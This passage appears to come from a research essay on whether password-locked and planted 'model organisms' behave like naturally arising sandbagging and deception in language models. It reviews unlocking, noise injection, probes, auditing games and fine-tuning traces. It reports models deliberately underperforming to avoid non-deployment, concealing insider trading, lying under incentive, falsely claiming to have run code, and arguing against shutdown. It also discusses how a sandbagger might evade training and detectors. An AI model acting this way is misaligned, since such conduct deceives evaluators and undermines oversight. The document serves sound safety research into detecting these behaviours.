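Chen and colleagues draw a similar contrast between programmed and emergent deception. Programmed deception is trained with an objective that rewards it, uses a limited range of strategies that people defined in advance, and occurs in a setting where researchers can contain it. Emergent deception comes from flaws in the data or rewards, can take any form the open world allows, and is much harder to detect. They still consider programmed deception valuable for research, because it lets researchers reproduce deceptive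 behaviour under control and study how training produces it. That is a good reason to build such models, but reproducing a behaviour does not establish that a detector will respond in the same way to the naturally arising version.

Researchers disagree about which published cases are emergent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) finds that most of the research it evaluates concerns systems designed to deceive, and contrasts these with experiments in which models lied without being trained to. Shkolnikov applies a stricter standard. In one well-known experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Nobody told it to lie, but Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and objective that organised the behaviour, and adds that pretraining may supply strategies too. This standard makes sense in an argument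 about whether models have goals of their own, but it is too strict for commutability, because companies will routinely give deployed models roles and objectives. A model that conceals something in response to an ordinary business prompt belongs among the patient samples if neither the prompt nor the training targeted the concealment.

Telling models to deceive can hide differences between them that matter when they deceive without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared models given only an incentive to lie with the same models instructed to lie. In the low-trust condition, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.4 per cent of cases with the incentive alone and in 87.5 per cent under instruction. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.1 and 85.9 per cent. The two models look almost equally deceptive under instruction, although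 DeepSeek lied more than five times as often as Gemini with the incentive alone. The lies also differed in kind, with omission, coercion and invented policies less frequent when the models had only an incentive.

### A difference-in-bias calculation for a locked model

The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators have 36 models that underperform naturally at programming. Fine-tuning raises their scores above the best prompted scores by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The evaluators also have a password-locked model, and they fine-tune nine fresh copies of it. The average rise is 45 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. In the notation of the difference-in-bias test:

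- *B*(locked) = 45
- *B*(natural) = 8
- *d* = 45 − 8 = 37

The uncertainty of the natural average is 12/√36 = 2, and that of the locked average is 4.5/√9 = 1.5. Together they give *u*(*d*) = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and the expanded uncertainty *U* is 1.9 × 2.5, or about 4.8. Suppose the evaluators had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 10 points. The interval from 32 to 42 lies entirely outside that limit, so the locked model is non-commutable for these two procedures.

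An evaluator who had only the locked model would conclude that fine-tuning brings out far more than prompting does. They might also adopt the rule that a rise of at least 20 points indicates a hidden capability. This rule would flag the locked model every time, but if rises in the natural cases are normally distributed, it would miss about five in six of those cases.

Some uses of a locked model do not require commutability. Ward classes password-locked models as worst cases, which are supposed to be harder than anything evaluators will meet in practice and need not be realistic. If an elicitation method succeeds on the harder problem, it should succeed on the easier one. The locked model then doesn't have to behave like natural cases, but someone still has to show that it is harder. If a method raised scores by 45 points on the locked model and only 8 on natural cases, that would suggest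 the lock is the easier problem. One commenter objected that hoping a built model is harder shows a poor security mindset, and Ward replied that the approach requires good reasons to believe it is.

### What a wrong sensitivity costs

A detector's sensitivity is the share of sandbagging models that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest models that it clears. If *p* is the probability of sandbagging before the test, the probability that remains after a negative result is:

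*p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent and that the detector has a specificity of 90 per cent and a sensitivity of 95 per cent, measured on constructed models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are sandbagging and 900 are not. The detector clears 5 of the 100 and 810 of the 900, so the chance that a cleared model is sandbagging is 5/815, or about 0.6 per cent.

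Now suppose that the sensitivity on natural cases is really 40 per cent. The detector still clears 810 honest models, but it also clears 60 sandbagging ones, so the chance that a cleared model is sandbagging rises to 60/870, or 6.9 per cent. This is 11 times the risk that the developer believes it is taking, and only about a third lower than the original 10 per cent. The share of flagged models that are sandbagging also falls, from 51 to 31 per cent.

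Further testing on the same constructed models would make the 95 per cent figure more precise but would not expose the mistake. Specificity could shift as well, because the honest models in the validation set may differ from those evaluators meet in practice. If specificity were really 70 per cent, the chance of sandbagging after a negative result would be 8.7 per cent.

### Where the analogy strains

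For many substances, a laboratory can determine the true concentration in a patient's blood with a slower reference method, but evaluators have no such method for measuring a model's full ability. A commutability test does not need one, because it only compares two procedures, but the lack of a true value limits what evaluators can conclude from the result. In the worked example, fine-tuning may have added only 8 points to the natural cases because they had little hidden ability, or because it failed to bring out the ability that was hidden.

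In some cases there may be no hidden fact to find. Shkolnikov told two models to choose secretly among ten options and answer only "DONE". Up to that point every run contained the same text and produced the same internal state, so no run could yet hold its own choice. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt instead assigned them a secret option, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. A constructed model is like the second case, because its builder put the secret there.

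The population is also much less stable than a population of patients. Human blood changes little from one decade to the next, whereas a new generation of models may have different abilities and training. *The Singapore Consensus* calls AI capabilities "broad, fast-moving, and context-dependent". Evaluators would therefore need to retest commutability for each generation, much as laboratories retest a new batch of a calibrator. Evaluators have the advantage of being able to copy a model exactly and measure it as often as they like, but they can't learn how natural cases vary from copies of one model, just as laboratories can't learn how patients vary from many tubes of one patient's blood.

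Many AI evaluations give a verdict rather than an amount. The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which defines commutability, states that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties", meaning properties such as blood group that have categories but no magnitude. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, report that metrologists disagree about this restriction, and that an international standard for reference materials with qualitative properties appeared in 2024. They propose working with the probability that a classifier assigns to each category.

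Evaluators can often do something similar, since most detectors compute a score before they apply a threshold. If evaluators have only the verdicts, they can compare how often two detectors flag constructed and natural cases, but this takes many more models. If a detector flags 40 per cent of 30 natural cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 18 percentage points either side. One verdict per model can also mislead. Shkolnikov found that a model could give a false answer while assigning a higher probability to the true one, because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

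The most serious difference from a blood sample is that a model may respond to the circumstances of the measurement. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager in the trading scenario already knew where the tip had come from. With positively worded questions, the models' preference for concealment was higher when the manager did not know, by 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. With negatively worded questions, the difference was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. Both what the manager knew and how the question was worded changed the reading, although each model's weights stayed the same.

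Chen and colleagues warn that artificial tests may overestimate deception because they contain many cues close together that a model is likely to act on. They also warn that models may game evaluations and hide behaviour that would appear in real use. A strategic sandbagger might underperform on the prompted test and also resist fine-tuning, so both procedures would give similarly low results. A simple password lock cannot do this because it responds only to its password.

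## Do trained-in locks behave like underperformance that arises naturally?

The main studies of password-locked models have no comparison group of naturally underperforming models, so they cannot make the comparison that a commutability test requires. They show how locks respond to particular methods and give reasons why natural cases might respond differently. Their closest example of a natural case is one model, Mistral Large, which underperformed after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment.

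### How few demonstrations undo a lock

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024, mostly using base models with about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Besides the programming lock described earlier, they locked models on mathematics, MMLU and explaining errors in code. They then fine-tuned each locked model on correct solutions, without the password, repeating the same examples many times.

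On tasks with written-out answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise.

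The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often scored far below their own results with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have missed some of its capabilities.

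When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so even training on bad answers weakened some of the locks. Finke and colleagues also rate password-locked models as not robust to further training.

Unlocking also spread beyond the problems in the demonstrations. In mathematics, 512 examples from a single branch or difficulty level restored performance on the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped with the other. Unlocking even spread between subjects that had separate passwords, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correct answers in general are a more salient category to the model than correct answers in biology. If so, a single mechanism controls the whole lock. Natural underperformance might have a different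 cause on each task, in which case fixing one task would not improve the others.

### When nobody can supply good answers

Evaluators can't always write good demonstrations, particularly if the hidden ability exceeds their own. They can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tried one such method, called expert iteration, in which the locked model attempts 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, and they repeat this 50 times.

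This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that there were few correct solutions to reward. Reinforcement learning failed altogether when the lock made the model produce words at random.

A hypothetical example shows why the locked model's starting accuracy matters so much. In each round, the researchers collect 640 attempts from the model and train it on 64 of them. If the model still gets 5 per cent of problems right, about 32 attempts are correct, enough to fill half the training set. If it gets only one in 10,000 right, there is a 6 per cent chance of even one correct answer. If there are none, the researchers train the model on a random selection of its own mistakes.

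Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may work better on their locked models than it would on a model that underperforms naturally. Even the locked model's poor answers were real attempts that sometimes succeeded. A naturally underperforming model might never show its hidden ability during training, leaving reinforcement learning nothing to strengthen.

They also suspect that the hidden ability was unusually salient. Making the lock had given the model practice at answering the same kinds of problem well, so good answers may have been easier to bring back than in a model without that practice. Their remaining concern is that a lock can be one simple rule. That would help explain why so little training removes it.

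### Locks that go deeper

Earlier research found that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which could by itself make locks easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models of 18 million weights, trained from scratch on a toy task. The models had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the locked models treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing.

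Models that learned the lock and the task together needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the task before the lock, though the number of demonstrations was still small. This supports the main result, but it also shows that how hard a lock is to remove depends on when in training it was added. Underperformance that developed over a long training run could be harder to remove than either kind of lock, and the toy task is too simple to show by how much.

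Hofstätter and colleagues made a sturdier lock in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used circuit breaking, which here meant training a model so that its activations moved away from their usual values when the password was missing. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden ability, but steering (altering a model's activations while it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction) failed on the circuit-broken models.

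*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* reports a similar contrast with a different technique. The researchers made three base models sandbag in four ways: by instruction, with a password lock, through reinforcement learning, and with a password lock reinforced by circuit breaking. They trained each of the last three kinds five times per base model, which gave 48 models. For each model, they compared its average activations when it answered as well as it could and when it held back. They then reset its activations while it was holding back to the normal value along the line between the two averages, at only one of its roughly 30 layers.

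This single edit recovered at least 70 per cent of the lost accuracy in 28 of the 33 models without circuit breaking, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. It worked on none of the 15 circuit-broken models, where the median recovery was 2 per cent. The researchers explain that in an ordinary lock, the early layers use one direction to encode an instruction to underperform, and a later layer uses this instruction when the model chooses its answer. An edit between these layers removes the instruction before it takes effect. Circuit breaking changes the model's whole internal state across many layers, so no single edit can undo it.

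The researchers could fully unlock both kinds of password-locked model by inserting the password's stored activations at every layer. A wrong password worked just as well if it had the same form, with a different word and number between the same vertical bars. The training prompts had contained either the correct password or none, so the models had apparently learned to respond to anything of that form. A model can therefore be password-locked without having learned to recognise its exact password.

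Both interventions copy activations from a condition in which the model performs well. Evaluators of a naturally underperforming model may not know of any such condition, and finding one would already solve their problem.

### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed detecting sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse. In a sandbagging model, it may damage whatever is suppressing its performance before it damages the ability itself, so the score goes up. The researchers tried 100 levels of noise with five random draws, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

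Models that were doing their best had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Models told to sandbag had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3, and two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1. These ratios are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the starting score. For example, a rise from 5 to 50 per cent gives a ratio of 10, but a rise from 50 to 95 per cent, which is also 45 points, gives 1.9.

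Mistral Large is a more interesting case for commutability because no one had trained or instructed it to underperform. It was prompted to do as well as it could on a set of school mathematics problems. In a note among the files it had to open, a developer had written that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved about 20 of 30 problems, and two of the noisy copies solved all 30. When the developer instead threatened not to deploy the model if it did badly, the ratio was only 1.075.

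This case is closer to natural underperformance than any lock is, but the researchers designed the note to produce underperformance and made sure the model read it. Tice and colleagues call the case their only study of sandbagging "in-the-wild" and say they do not know whether the method would work on sandbagging that arises during training.

The method also gave weaker results on other locks. Taylor and colleagues tried a variant on the two locked models from their auditing game, both of which had learned to imitate a weaker model. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The team had usually seen ratios of about 2 in models told to sandbag, so an evaluator who had calibrated the method on those models would probably have missed the two locked ones.

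### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues' game tested whether investigators could detect underperformance without raising false alarms. After a practice game with five simple models, the investigators received five harder ones. Two of these, Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and both met the ten-point requirement for a lock. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges that require software tools. The other three models were honest, but the builders had given two of them harmless habits to mislead the investigators. Oak had one of these habits too.

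The investigators spent up to 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, then up to 80 more with training allowed. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger or at most 50 per cent for an honest model.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
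| Oak | Locked on hacking challenges only; same habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives and repeats answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a small Llama model with idle layers added | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Coin tosses would get at most one of five right about 19 per cent of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence about any method, and the reasons for the mistakes are more informative. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of investigators.

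In phase one, the investigators relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Cedar's builders had trained it to match the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, gives to each possible next word. Its mistakes looked so ordinary that the investigators named it as the only model that should be deployed. They found it suspicious that Yew repeated failed commands, though Yew was a padded copy of the same Llama, which they also had as a trusted model for comparison. Some prompts raised the honest models' scores more than Cedar's, so prompting was no more reliable than reading the answers.

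#### What the probes found

The investigators also trained probes to detect deception. They told each model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest character, gave it simple true or false statements, and trained the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. The probes gave Cedar high scores across many tests. These scores were higher than when the same model was given its password, even after controlling for whether its answers were right. The investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on this result.

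The probes had faults that justified some of this caution. Double negatives set them off in Baobab and Oak, and the researchers could not remove the effect. Maple also looked deceptive at first, but not when they later compared it with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. On Oak, the probes' scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when it had its password. Even Cedar gave a puzzling result in noughts and crosses, where the scores were higher when the model played well than when it blundered.

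After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of a model following instructions to sandbag. The probes responded to Cedar on the hacking challenges and noughts and crosses, but not on a reasoning test where Cedar was also underperforming, and they did not detect Oak. So instructed sandbagging was an unreliable stand-in even for another constructed form of sandbagging.

#### What one demonstration did

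In phase two, the investigators fine-tuned models on a single correct answer from a Claude model. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password, and the investigators identified it correctly. They had no time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers later did, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Oak's password had raised that score by only 13 points, so the demonstration must have done more than remove the lock, perhaps by improving the model's general approach to the task. The score with the password is a useful reference, but it isn't always a ceiling, and the gain from fine-tuning can be much larger than the amount the lock was hiding.

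Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted Llama model also gained on some of the reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100 per cent after training, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could repeat the winning game from the demonstration. The procedure also favoured large gains, since the investigators repeated the training many times and kept the version with the biggest improvement.

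Some of these gains may have come from underperformance that arose naturally. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the original models may already have been under-elicited on some tasks before the game. If so, Baobab's 10-point gain came from ordinary under-elicitation and can be compared with Oak's 35-point gain. However, nobody knew how much hidden ability Baobab had, so its gain cannot confirm that it was under-elicited.

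Training on one task raised Cedar's scores on other tasks but had almost no such effect on Oak. A science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 in noughts and crosses. The easy transfer between tasks that Greenblatt and colleagues found therefore depends on how broad the lock is. An evaluator would need to know how selective natural underperformance is before choosing Cedar or Oak as a stand-in for it.

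The investigators also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Hofstätter and colleagues, among others, had recovered hidden abilities this way, but the training raised none of the scores in the game. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training material much closer to the tests.

### Easier to undo, harder to detect

Taylor and colleagues warn that their locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's goals or reasoning. A lock is a trained response, and once fine-tuning has broken it, the model has no goal that would lead it to restore the lock. A model that deliberately underperforms might do well whenever it recognises that it is being trained, leaving training nothing to correct, and still underperform elsewhere. It might also fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has no good answers to reward.

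Tice and colleagues have a related concern that fine-tuning changes a model's existing mechanisms only slightly, so it may remove a habit that fine-tuning put there but have much less effect on one that developed during the main training. These arguments are plausible, but the only relevant measurement comes from the toy experiment in which locks learned from the start took two to four times as much data to undo.

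Trained-in locks may make underperformance look harder to detect than it would be if it arose naturally. Training gave Cedar and Oak a policy for when and how to underperform, so they did not have to work it out, and the investigators had no reasoning to read. A model without such training might have to decide which tasks to fail and how to make its errors believable, and it might do so in writing. Mistral Large wrote in one of its wrong answers, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range." An evaluator who read that could detect the underperformance without adding noise to the weights.

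Locks may also be hard for probes to detect if the model has no representation of itself as holding back. Taylor and colleagues place their locked models "somewhere between benign under-elicited models and coherently scheming models". One sandbagger in the practice game was trained on examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. Probes worked better on that model, as did prompts that tried to make it incriminate itself. But Taylor and colleagues built their locks with future models in mind, which may not need to write out reasoning to sandbag. They also accept that a real sandbagger might not think of itself as one.

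An evaluator who tests only on trained-in locks may be both too confident about elicitation and too pessimistic about detection.

### When a lock works as a hard test

Ward defends locks as worst cases by arguing that a method which succeeds on a harder problem should also succeed on an easier one. A builder can make a lock hard to spot by training the model to imitate a weaker one almost perfectly, removing every sign of intent and choosing which tasks it fails. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such good concealment by accident.

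This defence is strongest for methods that read a model's answers. Cedar is probably harder to catch by reading than a model that has to reason its way to a wrong answer, so a method that reliably caught models like Cedar would deserve some trust on natural cases. The methods in the game failed, which shows that a model can underperform without leaving visible signs, but they might still catch a model like Mistral Large, which wrote down what it was doing.

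The defence does not hold for elicitation by fine-tuning, because a trained-in lock is probably easier to remove than natural underperformance. A single demonstration unlocked both Cedar and Oak, but a model that resists training for a reason may not respond in the same way. Failures to unlock a model are more informative than successes. If weak demonstrations cannot fully remove a simple password lock, or a demonstration of one task cannot unlock Oak on another, evaluators have little reason to rely on those methods when underperformance is harder to remove.

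How well a lock tests prompting has to be judged case by case. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models are a poor test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), because they made no special effort to protect the locks against them. Cedar, however, did resist the prompts in the game. Circuit-broken locks withstand steering and single-layer edits, but fine-tuning can still undo them, so whether a lock is a hard test depends on the method being tested.

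A lock is not necessarily harder than the real problem if a developer has deliberately trained a model to deceive its evaluators. Taylor and colleagues describe their game as representative of this situation, in which the failure to detect Cedar is direct evidence against the methods the investigators used.

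## Do detectors learn the behaviour or the traces of planting it?

A detector trained on constructed models can learn the traces of planting instead of the behaviour, much as an assay can respond to the preservative in a calibrator instead of the hormone. Researchers often train a detector to separate models with a planted lock or behaviour from the unmodified models they started with. Every positive example has then gone through an extra round of fine-tuning, and no negative example has. This confound lets a detector get a perfect score by recognising fine-tuning.

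In a hypothetical example, researchers plant underperformance in 40 models and keep an unmodified version of each. A detector that responds only to recent fine-tuning separates the two groups with an AUROC of 1.0. An auditor then uses it on 100 models from different companies. Ten of them underperform because of something in their ordinary training, and 30 of the other 90 were recently fine-tuned on a company's own documents. The detector flags those 30 and misses all ten that underperform.

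*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained against the base model flagged about 99 per cent of examples from harmless fine-tunes.

Detectors that read only a model's answers can fail in a similar way, by recognising which model wrote them. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that turn a text into a list of numbers and classify it as deceptive or honest. The detector caught 89 per cent of the sandbagging in an evaluation that mixed texts from different models, but 2 per cent when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. The detectors also very accurately separated honest texts by one model from honest texts by another. That comparison is easy to run on any detector, since it needs no planted model.

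Lin and colleagues found another confound in trusted monitoring, in which a model that the developer trusts rates another model's work for suspiciousness. The ratings depended heavily on whether an answer was wrong, so such a monitor will give high suspicion ratings to an honest model that is bad at the task. Checking whether a model's answers were consistent across contexts worked better, catching 67 per cent of sandbagging with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

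### How to read a planted topic from unrelated text

Planting a behaviour by fine-tuning can leave traces in the model, which a detector might learn instead of the behaviour itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that these traces are strong enough to reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when it processes unrelated text.

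A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, which compute activations for each token. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both the fine-tuned model and the original. They looked at the middle layer and at the first five tokens of each sample. For each position *j*, they calculated the average difference in activations:

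*δ*(*j*) = average over all samples of [*h*(fine-tuned, *j*) − *h*(original, *j*)]

Both models process the same samples, which have no topic in common, so whatever remains in the average is a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

The researchers used two existing techniques to turn this shift into words. A model normally converts its last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that conversion directly to *δ* and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats the pattern of a token followed by an arrow and the same token. The researchers inserted a scaled copy of *δ* at the end of this prompt and recorded which token the model predicted next. For a model trained on invented documents about baking cakes, the top token was "Culinary".

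Patchscope gave the better results. Between 20 and 80 per cent of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, as graded by another language model.

They also used *δ* for steering, adding a multiple of it to the activations at every position while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. They chose the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. One request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained to love cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks. Across the models, steered answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the method does not use that data.

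The study covered 33 constructed models of four kinds, built on seven underlying models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice and misbehaved more widely as a result. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word, and the last had come to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

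To test whether an auditor could use the traces, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Other agents instead got the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Agents could also send a limited number of further prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, giving 2 for identifying the broad purpose and at least 4 for getting most of the specifics right.

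| What the agent had | Further prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues describe their agent as over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The baseline in that ratio is only 1 per cent, so the ratio would change a great deal if the weaker agent had been right a few more times. The gap between 91 and 39 per cent is more reliable evidence. Even without sending any prompts, an agent with the activation differences did much better than one that could send 50 prompts but saw only answers.

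### Why traces this strong are unrealistic

Planted models would still be fair test cases for methods that read training traces if ordinary training left equally clear ones. Minder and colleagues therefore applied the same analysis to chat training, the broad fine-tuning that turns a model which only continues text into an assistant. They found few or no traces. Adapting models to a particular subject area, which is narrower than chat training but broader than planting one fact, left weaker traces than planting did, and the analysis could partly detect them.

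They also compared ten false-fact models with their versions from before chat training, so that the difference in activations included the effects of chat training as well as the planting. The agent still did about as well. The short final round of narrow training was still the easiest to read from the activation difference, although the broad training before it had changed the model in many more ways.

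The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. All of the fine-tuning documents share a topic, so a model can reduce its errors on them by representing that topic constantly. To test this explanation, they removed the shift while the model was running:

*h*(new) = *P* × *h*(original) + (1 − *P*) × *h*(fine-tuned)

Here *P* keeps the part of the activations in the direction of *δ*. The equation replaces that part with the original model's value and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model has overfitted, removing the shift should make its predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much in fine-tuning that replacing activations in almost any direction disrupted it.

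A behaviour that arises in ordinary training comes from varied data and several objectives, so Minder and colleagues expect it to leave much weaker and more scattered signals than a planted one. A technique that finds planted behaviour through its strong signal may therefore miss the natural version. They recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, which weakens the traces of planting.

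This is a serious problem for model diffing and for any probe whose negative examples come from the original model. It matters less for a probe trained on honest and dishonest answers from one fine-tuned model, because a constant shift is present in both kinds of answer and can't help separate them.

### Other effects of narrow fine-tuning

The study grew out of a practical problem. Slocum, one of its contributors, wanted to test auditing methods on models with planted false facts, but the models kept mentioning the facts in situations that had little to do with them, which made the audit too easy. In their post *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum list this problem, salience, among several reasons to be careful with such models. The study later measured it using activation differences.

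Narrow training also corrects a model only on the narrow task, so strange behaviour can develop elsewhere unchecked. A constructed model may then have faults that its builders neither planted nor know about, and a detector could learn those instead of the planted behaviour.

They also suspect, like Tice and colleagues, that behaviour learned in this way is more fragile. A commenter who had worked on the password-locked models agreed, and guessed that unlocking a model would take two to ten times as many demonstrations as the study had estimated. On tasks where one demonstration was enough, that would still mean only two to ten.

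Cloud and Slocum also give reasons why the differences may not matter. Companies sometimes fine-tune models narrowly, for example when customers train their own versions through OpenAI's service, and planted models closely resemble those models. A future model with a hostile plan might also represent that plan constantly, even during unrelated work, and a salient implant would then imitate it well.

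Another commenter objected that every training technique except pretraining on web text is narrow and causes the same problems in the most advanced models. Minder and colleagues found almost none of the traces from chat training, which is evidence against the objection for salience. The objection could still hold for unspecified behaviour and fragility, which activation differences do not measure.

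### A harmless model made in the same way

A laboratory can find out what an additive does to an assay by adding it to a sample that lacks the substance being measured. The equivalent for a planted model is a harmless model that differs from it only in the behaviour. Both should start from the same model and train on the same prompts, with the same settings and number of steps, but the harmless one should learn good answers. A detector that flags both is responding to something other than the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues also encountered false alarms on honest models in their auditing game, and an evaluator cannot interpret such alarms without these controls.

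Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built controls of this kind for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. In these controls, misbehaviour outside the training subject generally stayed close to its original level. The harmful answers therefore caused the misalignment, and fine-tuning on that subject or in that format was not enough to produce it. But each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the study cannot show how much the difference within a pair would vary if the training were repeated.

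The choice of control can change the measured size of an effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an unmodified Qwen model complied with 13 per cent of harmful requests and a version fine-tuned on harmful data complied with 38 per cent, a rise of 25 points. A version fine-tuned on harmless data refused 79 per cent of the requests, against the unmodified model's 87 per cent. This 8-point drop could be noise, because the set of requests was small. If it is real, about a third of the apparent effect of the harmful data came from fine-tuning itself.

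Evaluators can sometimes use other planted models as controls. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, and tested it on the two sandbagging models from the auditing game and on models trained to misbehave in other ways. With the add-on, the two sandbaggers reported some form of sandbagging more often than any of the other models did. The other models were also narrowly fine-tuned, so general signs of narrow fine-tuning cannot easily explain the difference. However, the reports did not describe the specific ways in which the two sandbaggers underperformed.

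#### Learning speed as a detector

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested one detector using several kinds of control with different strengths. The detector fine-tunes a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small random share of its trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that does not.

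The researchers planted five behaviours, including flattery and arguing against being shut down. Each appeared only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Each planted model had a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, drew out the behaviour about equally often from the planted models and their controls. When the researchers trained 5 per cent of each model's weights on examples of the behaviour, every planted model learned it more fully than its control.

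The controls were not perfectly matched, because the planted models had about twice as much training. Each planted model had about 7,200 training examples and each control about 3,600, and all of them went through their data five times. A model that has had more fine-tuning could conceivably learn any new behaviour faster.

A second experiment makes this unlikely. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five planted models on examples of all five behaviours. Although the models had received almost the same amount of training, four of them learned their own behaviour, but not the others, nearly as well with 5 per cent of the weights as with all the weights. The fifth model had been planted with leaving a task unfinished, which none of the five models learned easily.

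The original confound returned when they tested seven AuditBench models, because they compared these with their unmodified Qwen base model. The method separated the two groups, but without a harmless fine-tune for comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the hidden behaviours.

Kane and colleagues also studied naturally arising behaviours. Earlier researchers had found that Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and that Qwen 3.6 35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights, Qwen reached 64 per cent of the level of false claims it reached with full fine-tuning. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs. Because these were different behaviours in the same model, neither planting nor the model's identity could explain the difference.

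Those two behaviours may be harder to teach any model, since safety training usually works against both. Gemma's controls were more neutral. It had to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence, and it needed at least 25 per cent of the weights to learn either one as well as with full fine-tuning, whereas 5 per cent was enough for distress. So the method appears to respond to something besides the traces of planting. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and it requires the auditor to know which behaviour to look for.

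### Labelling the model or labelling the answer

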